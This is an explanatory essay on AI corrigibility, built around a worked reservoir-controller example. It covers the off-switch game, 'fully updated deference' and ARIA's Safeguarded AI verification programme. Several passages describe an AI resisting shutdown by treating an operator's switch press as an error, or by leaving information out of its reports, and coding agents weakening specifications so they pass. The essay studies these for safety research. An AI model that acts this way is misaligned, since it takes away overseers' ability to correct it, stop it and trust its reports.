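A system that is unsure about an action could ask a person instead of blocking it. Researchers study this with *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows the utility function. The machine has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it based on what the person does.

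*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small game of this type. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the machine's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the action's value at random before play starts and shows it only to the person.

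Suppose the controller plans to open the gates wide tonight. With probability 0.7, this is worth 10 to the town. With probability 0.3, there are festival tents on the river meadow and it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The operator has access to the festival calendar, but the controller does not.

acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

waiting for the operator: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

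The controller gains 6 by waiting, because the operator stops it only when the action would do damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this gain is never negative if the person always decides correctly. The gain is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. A machine that maximises the person's utility then has no reason to disable its off switch.

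Waiting helps because of what the operator knows. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the controller would do better to act. It would have no more reason to allow a random press than a lightning strike that cuts the power.

The gain also shrinks as the machine becomes less uncertain. The last column of this table is for an operator who makes the wrong decision one time in five.

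| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, operator always right | Waiting, operator wrong 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If a machine is certain that an action is right, acting immediately and waiting for a perfect operator's approval have the same expected payoff. If the operator is fallible, acting without asking has the higher expected payoff once the probability that the action is right exceeds about 0.89. Any penalty for waiting has a similar effect. If the delay reduces the payoff by 0.3, consulting even a perfect operator is worthwhile only while that probability is below 0.985.

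Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of correction)

The machine defers when it is very uncertain and the person is responsive, meaning they become sharply more likely to approve an action as its value rises. The person can then correct the machine by overturning its best guess. The machine stops deferring when it is confident and the person is erratic. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

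In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that, so that it would always defer, made it less useful, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The reservoir's drafts show how much a good answer could be worth. Plan R has the lowest expected violation probability, 0.0114. If the controller could first find out which draft was right, it would choose P under A or B and T under C, and the expected violation would fall to

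0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0032

This is less than a third of the previous figure. But the off-switch game assumes that a person knows the answer, and the council, the farmers and the ecologists disagree about it.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the machine defers because the person's decision gives it information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person the only source of that information. If there were other sources, the machine might do better to disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

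Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, developed this into an objection that he called the problem of *fully updated deference*. A capable machine could learn what people value from records, conversations and experiments. Once it had all the evidence it could get, it would learn almost nothing new from a person's command to stop. It would then pursue whatever its beliefs favoured, and shutdown would interfere with that.

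The festival example shows the change. Suppose the operator, who is wrong one time in five, presses the switch, and the controller has some way to ignore her. By Bayes' rule, the press lowers the probability that opening the gates is good:

| Before the press | After the press | Value of opening the gates anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37 | −8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 8.8 |

The less certain controller obeys her, while the more certain one takes full account of her decision but treats the press as a probable error and opens the gates.

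Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent this. A controller might still give the action a 0.3 chance of being harmful after learning everything available, and expect the operator to know no more than it does. Her press is then no better than a random one, and acting is worth 1. A machine defers because it expects the person's decision to reduce its uncertainty.

One reply is that a machine in this position should act. If its beliefs are sound, it overrides people only when they are making a mistake by their own standards, as with the toddler in the car. On this view, deference is useful while the machine is learning and fades when it is no longer needed.

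That reply depends heavily on the condition that the machine's beliefs are sound. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed with small worked examples that errors in the machine's model of what people might value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the reservoir's designers left out the ecologists' draft. The river is running dry, and the operator orders the controller to stop. Neither of the remaining drafts would justify the order, so the controller treats it as operator error, however often she repeats it.

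People install an off switch mostly for cases like this, in which they have made a mistake they don't know about. A machine whose obedience depends on a correct list of candidates is least likely to obey when the list is wrong. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify, rather than on all the machine's beliefs.

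Defenders of assistance games can answer that the controller should assign some probability to harms that nobody has listed. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to opening the gates being worth 10, and 0.01 to its doing some unlisted damage worth −1,000. Acting at once then has an expected value of −0.1, so the controller asks the operator first. If the operator presses the switch, the probability of unlisted damage rises to about 4 per cent, the expected value of going ahead drops to −29, and the controller obeys. The method works as long as the damage is grave enough and the controller assigns a high enough probability to the operator noticing it. But a controller with these beliefs will ask about nearly everything, and the designers have to make up the −1,000. If they choose −100 instead, acting at once has an expected value of 8.9, and going ahead after a press still has one of 5.7, so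 the controller would ignore the switch.

Another reason to defer to people is that they may have information the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's utility function could choose a disastrous action if it lacked crucial information. The operator who can see tents on the meadow is worth consulting however well the controller models the town's values. This reason lasts as long as she can see things the controller can't detect, and it weakens as the town connects more cameras to the controller.

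The reservoir's engineers can avoid part of the problem with a switch that the controller cannot disable, such as the expiring tokens described earlier. But the operator still has to decide when to use it. If most of what she knows about the river comes from the controller's reports, a controller that predicts she will make a mistake can avoid shutdown by omitting information from them.

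## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A guard that blocks risky gate settings and an operator who can switch the controller off both need a statement of what counts as harm. Someone must turn "no home may flood" into a formula, and no proof can show that the formula matches the sentence. Engineers can work out what the formula implies in particular cases and show those cases to people who know what was meant. Each of the next five checks does this for a reservoir formula that contains a deliberate mistake.

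### Formulas that are true for trivial reasons

The designers want the gates fully open whenever the reservoir is nearly full, and an engineer writes

□ (storage > 50,000,000 → gates fully open)

The world model records storage in millions of cubic metres, so a nearly full reservoir has a storage of 58. The condition before the arrow is therefore never true. An "if… then" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, so every controller passes, including one that keeps the gates shut all year. Engineers call such a formula *vacuous*.

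To detect this, they ask the verifier whether any trajectory in the world model meets the condition:

◇ (storage > 50,000,000)

If nothing the gates do can violate the formula, it requires nothing of them. Engineers can also replace "gates fully open" with "gates shut" and verify again. If the controller still passes, the words after the arrow have no effect on the result.

The first test has to cover every possible gate setting, not only those the controller chooses. After the engineer corrects the number to 50, a cautious controller might always keep storage below 50 and so never have to open the gates fully. In that case the controller is behaving well and the formula is sound.

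Probability limits can be nearly vacuous. Suppose the requirement is

P≥0.999 (□≤365 (extreme storm → gates fully open))

and an extreme storm has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. A controller that keeps the gates shut in every extreme storm still satisfies the formula with probability 0.9995 and passes. The engineers should limit the probability of failure *given* that an extreme storm occurs.

Contradictory assumptions can make a whole proof worthless. If one engineer assumes that inflow never exceeds 6 million cubic metres a day, and another adds a yearly storm that brings 9 million in a day, no trajectory fits both. Any statement about all trajectories that fit the assumptions is then true, because there are none. A quick test is to run the verifier on an absurd claim, such as that homes flood every day. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

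### Breaking the controller on purpose

The river stays within its banks if the dam releases at most 6 million cubic metres a day. Suppose an engineer turns this into a weekly limit:

□ (release over the past 7 days ≤ 42 million)

After the controller passes verification, the engineers test the formula by making copies of the controller, each with one deliberate change, and running the verifier on every copy. Software testers call these copies *mutants*.

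| Mutant | Weekly release | Result | Effect on the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases 8 million every day | 56 million | fails | River overflows when the streams are high |
| Releases 8 million on four days and 3 million on three | 41 million | passes | River overflows when the streams are high |
| Never opens the gates | 0 | passes | Water spills over the dam |
| Opens the gates an hour later each day | at most 42 million | passes | None |

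The second mutant shows the mistake. The dam releases 8 million, and the streams below it can add 4 million, but the river holds only 10 million.

Someone has to examine every mutant that passes, because not all of them point to a fault. The fourth is harmless and should pass. The third is dangerous, but the separate limit on storage rules it out. The engineers can confirm this by verifying the mutant against the whole specification.

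The method finds only the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant. For example, if nobody has considered that cold releases harm spawning fish, nobody will create a mutant that releases cold water.

### Trajectories with known verdicts

The town wants the river to recover within 30 days whenever it runs low:

□ (low → ◇≤30 recovered)

This time the world model advances in steps of five minutes, so the formula requires recovery within two and a half hours. The engineers check the formula against the log of a summer when the river took 12 days to recover, a time everybody considered acceptable. That is 3,456 steps, so the formula rejects the log, and the engineers find the mistake.

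A formula is too strict if it rejects an acceptable log, and too lax if it accepts an unacceptable one. A well-run reservoir has few unacceptable logs, so the engineers will have to simulate most of them. No log can show that a formula lacks a deadline, because the river might still recover after the log ends.

A single log can't test the town's main requirement either, because that requirement limits a probability. The engineers can test it with whole policies instead. If homes flooded twice in fifty years under the old operating rule, the verifier should reject that rule by a wide margin. If the old rule passes, the formula or the world model is wrong.

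### A case on which two candidates differ

When a sentence has two readings, the engineers can write both as formulas and look for a situation that separates them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help with this, and also to suggest new specifications and criticise existing ones. For two candidates φ₁ and φ₂, the program searches for a trajectory that the world model allows and that satisfies

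(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)

Suppose the rule is "Once a warning goes out, the sirens must sound until the river falls." An engineer writes the first of these formulas, and a colleague writes the second:

□ (warning issued → (sirens U falling))

□ (warning issued → (sirens U below 3 metres))

The search finds a storm with two peaks. The warning goes out on Monday.

| Day | River level | Sirens |
|---|---|---|
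| Monday | 3.8 metres | on |
| Tuesday | 3.6 metres | off |
| Wednesday | 4.4 metres | off |

This week satisfies the first formula, because the river was falling on Tuesday, but violates the second. The engineers can ask the council whether the sirens should have stopped on Tuesday. Council members can answer without reading either formula, and a "no" eliminates the first. Four such questions narrow 16 candidates to one if each eliminates half of those that remain.

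If an exhaustive search finds no trajectory on which the two candidate formulas disagree, the choice between them doesn't matter unless the world model changes. The check also can't find a mistake that both candidates share. For example, if neither formula provides for residents who can't hear the sirens, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

### Translating the formula back into English

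The council asks that operators inspect the spillway within seven days of every storm, and an engineer writes

◇≤7 (storm → inspected)

In English, this means "At some point in the next seven days, either there is no storm or the operators inspect the spillway." A single calm day satisfies it. The engineer should have written

□ (storm → ◇≤7 inspected)

Few council members would spot a misplaced bracket, but most could see that the English sentence is wrong.

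Whoever translates the formula back into English should not see the original sentence, because they may just repeat it. Using the same language model for both translations is also risky. Suppose the council wants operators to test the gates "biweekly", meaning twice a week. The model interprets this as every two weeks, writes a 14-day deadline, and translates the deadline back as "biweekly". The two English versions match, but the formula is wrong. A simple program with a fixed phrase for each symbol would produce clumsier English, but it would translate the deadline as "within 14 days", which would reveal the mistake.

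### Formulas written by language models

These checks matter more as AI systems do more of the writing. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She expects that, as machines produce more of the proofs, people will have to rely mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and so should audit those most carefully.

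In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, points out that a proof checker gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to game than a set of tests. That is true if the specification is fixed. A system that also writes the specification can weaken it, as some coding agents have done by restricting it to an easy case.

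Passing verification doesn't show that a formula is faithful, so researchers need another way to measure how often a model's formulas are. They can compare each formula with an expert's version, run it on examples with known verdicts, or have a second model read it. Each method makes mistakes, and the overall score can hide them. Suppose a model writes 100 formulas, of which 80 are faithful, and the method accepts 95 per cent of the faithful ones and 20 per cent of the others. It accepts 76 + 4 = 80 formulas, so the reported score of 80 per cent is correct even though the method wrongly accepted 4 formulas and wrongly rejected 4.

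A specification usually needs several formulas, and one unfaithful formula may be enough to flood the town. In this example, 95 per cent of the accepted formulas are faithful. If a specification has 20 of them and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are faithful is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

Translations of mathematics can also be checked by whether they help to prove other results. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how to train a model to translate mathematical texts into formal statements, and would count a translation as correct if a program can prove it and it helps to prove other results in the way the original did. A mistranslated theorem is likely to fail that test, because later theorems depend on it. Hardly anything depends on a safety specification in this way, so a wrong one can go unnoticed until the system is running.

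Specifications are also easier to write and check for software than for a reservoir. When an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the specification can often be that the new program does the same as the old one. The predicates refer to values inside a computer, and engineers can rerun the program thousands of times. At the reservoir, "flooded" has to match water in real cellars, engineers can't flood the town to test a formula, and no earlier system does exactly what the town wants. Accuracy measured on software therefore probably overstates how well the same model would write specifications for a reservoir.

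Accuracy is even harder to measure when the subject is people. Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification for a medical AI system would require it to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. Experts would have to agree on a formal version of that before anyone could grade a model's attempt. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and ecology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

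### Whose answers count

All five checks end with a person answering a question, and the people of the town may give different answers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that acceptable risks should ideally come from collective deliberation, but they don't say how to organise it. ARIA has funded six teams to work on the link between specifications and society, with members from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. In May 2026 Ammann still listed the problem among the programme's open challenges. She wants processes in which the people affected discuss acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods that work when their preferences are only partly known.

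The choice of method can change the result. The council, the farmers and the ecologists have to choose among plans P, R and T, and each group judges the plans by its own draft. If each group has one vote, P wins two to one because it has the lowest violation probability under the council's and the farmers' drafts, but the river then runs dry two years in five.

The standard bargaining method, which John Nash proposed in 1950, starts from what will happen if the groups fail to agree. It then picks the plan for which the product of everyone's gains over that outcome is largest. Suppose that without an agreement the old operating rule stays in force, and that it breaks the council's draft in 3 per cent of years, the farmers' in 5 per cent and the ecologists' in 45 per cent. The gains, in percentage points, are:

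| Plan | Council | Farmers | Ecologists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5 | 69.6 |
| R | 2.6 | 3 | 42 | 327.6 |
| T | 1 | 3 | 43 | 129 |

The groups would settle on R. The method doesn't need a common scale for flooded homes and dry rivers, because doubling all of one group's figures doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

The formula's result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose a court would order the dam to keep the river flowing, so that without an agreement the ecologists' draft fails in only 3.1 per cent of years. They would then reject P, which is far worse for them. R would gain them only 0.1 points and T would gain them 1.1, so the products are 0.78 for R and 3.3 for T, and T wins even though it floods homes five times as often as R. A group can also gain influence by splitting in two, because its gains then count twice. The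 formula can't settle which groups take part or what happens if they don't agree, so somebody has to decide both before anyone calculates a product.

The choice of whom to consult also matters when there is no vote. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team in the programme that works on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Such interviews are a good way to learn how the system works and where AI could help, but a poor way to decide how great a risk of shortage is acceptable, because patients are the ones who would go without medicine.

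### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple, the lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", set it up to put that paper's scheme into practice. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers that verify its outputs.

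ARIA asked the 22 projects in the theoretical part of the programme to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications, controllers and proofs. Together they are meant to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. The languages should cover discrete choices such as gate settings, continuous quantities such as water levels, ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. For example, Ammann wants to be able to write a specification that limits how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. She compares the programme's goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of relational databases, which became the basis for SQL.

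Much of the tooling relies on *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the reservoir, a certificate could assign a danger score to every state. The score is never negative, is at least 1 whenever homes are flooded, and on average doesn't rise from one day to the next. The chance that homes ever flood is then no higher than the score on the first day, so a starting score of 0.00001 proves that the town's limit is met. An AI system can search for such a score by any method, because a small, trusted program only has to confirm the three properties.

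Other teams are designing ways for people to write and audit specifications. Ammann wants tools that help people express requirements they have never put into words, and tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The earlier checks on reservoir formulas are simple tools of the second kind.

The programme has changed direction several times. In 2025 it planned a single £18 million award for machine learning research, which ARIA (2025) intended to lead to AI systems that manage physical infrastructure with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple cancelled the award that autumn, and the money went to the tools instead. He told ARIA that each new model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. He had already thought he would probably select no team.

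The plan for integrating the teams' formalisms changed at about the same time. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post about a 60-person meeting in Edinburgh, one researcher was originally supposed to integrate them all, which would have been a huge job.

ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The cancelled call would have covered systems like a reservoir controller, although Ammann still lists water operations among possible later uses.

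By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, and the supply-chain team had built a library and mathematical models of its industry's processes. Ink & Switch, a software research laboratory, had given a first public account of its project for the programme in *Introducing GAIOS*. In August 2026 ARIA listed seven of the 22 theory projects as closed and 15 as active. It still described the document defining the languages as an intended output.

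The turn to cybersecurity makes specification easier, because the important properties concern software. It also allows testing by deliberate attack, which the reservoir's engineers can't easily copy. *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of a call that opened in September 2026, describes funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate *red team* attacks each verified system. If the attackers break a component whose proof is correct, then the specification, the assumptions about attackers or the match between the proof and the real machine must be wrong. Ammann cites an encouraging precedent, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

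### A proof as one part of a safety case

Before the town installs the controller, its engineers will have to convince a regulator who didn't take part in the work. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and that outsiders need a reason to believe it applies to the actual system. Safety engineers have a standard form for this, the *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use them too.

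The reservoir's safety case might rest on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The formula states what the town requires | Results of the checks, and the council's recorded decisions |
| The world model covers what the river can do | Rainfall records, physics, cautious assumptions |
| The controller meets the formula under the model | The proof |
| The program at the dam is the one the engineers verified | A digital signature that operators check at every restart |
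| Operators will act if an assumption fails | Alarm tests and drills |

The proof supports only the third claim. Suppose the regulator thinks the other four have chances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 per cent of being false. The chance that at least one of them is false could then be as high as 10 per cent. The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies only if all four are true. More work on the proof can't reduce that 10 per cent, but another month of checking the formula might.

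Feakins and colleagues criticise many recent safety cases for advanced AI. One presents evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. An engineer who offered the proof as direct support for "the reservoir is safe" would make the same mistake.

Feakins and colleagues also object that developers tend to write the safety case just before release and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step. They warn against "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision already made. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and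 colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

For the reservoir, this means the council should approve the formula before the engineers design the controller, while the formula is still easy to change. It also means reopening the safety case when the town changes. If a developer builds houses on the river meadow, the controller and its proof stay the same, but the engineers have to check again that "flooded" covers every home.
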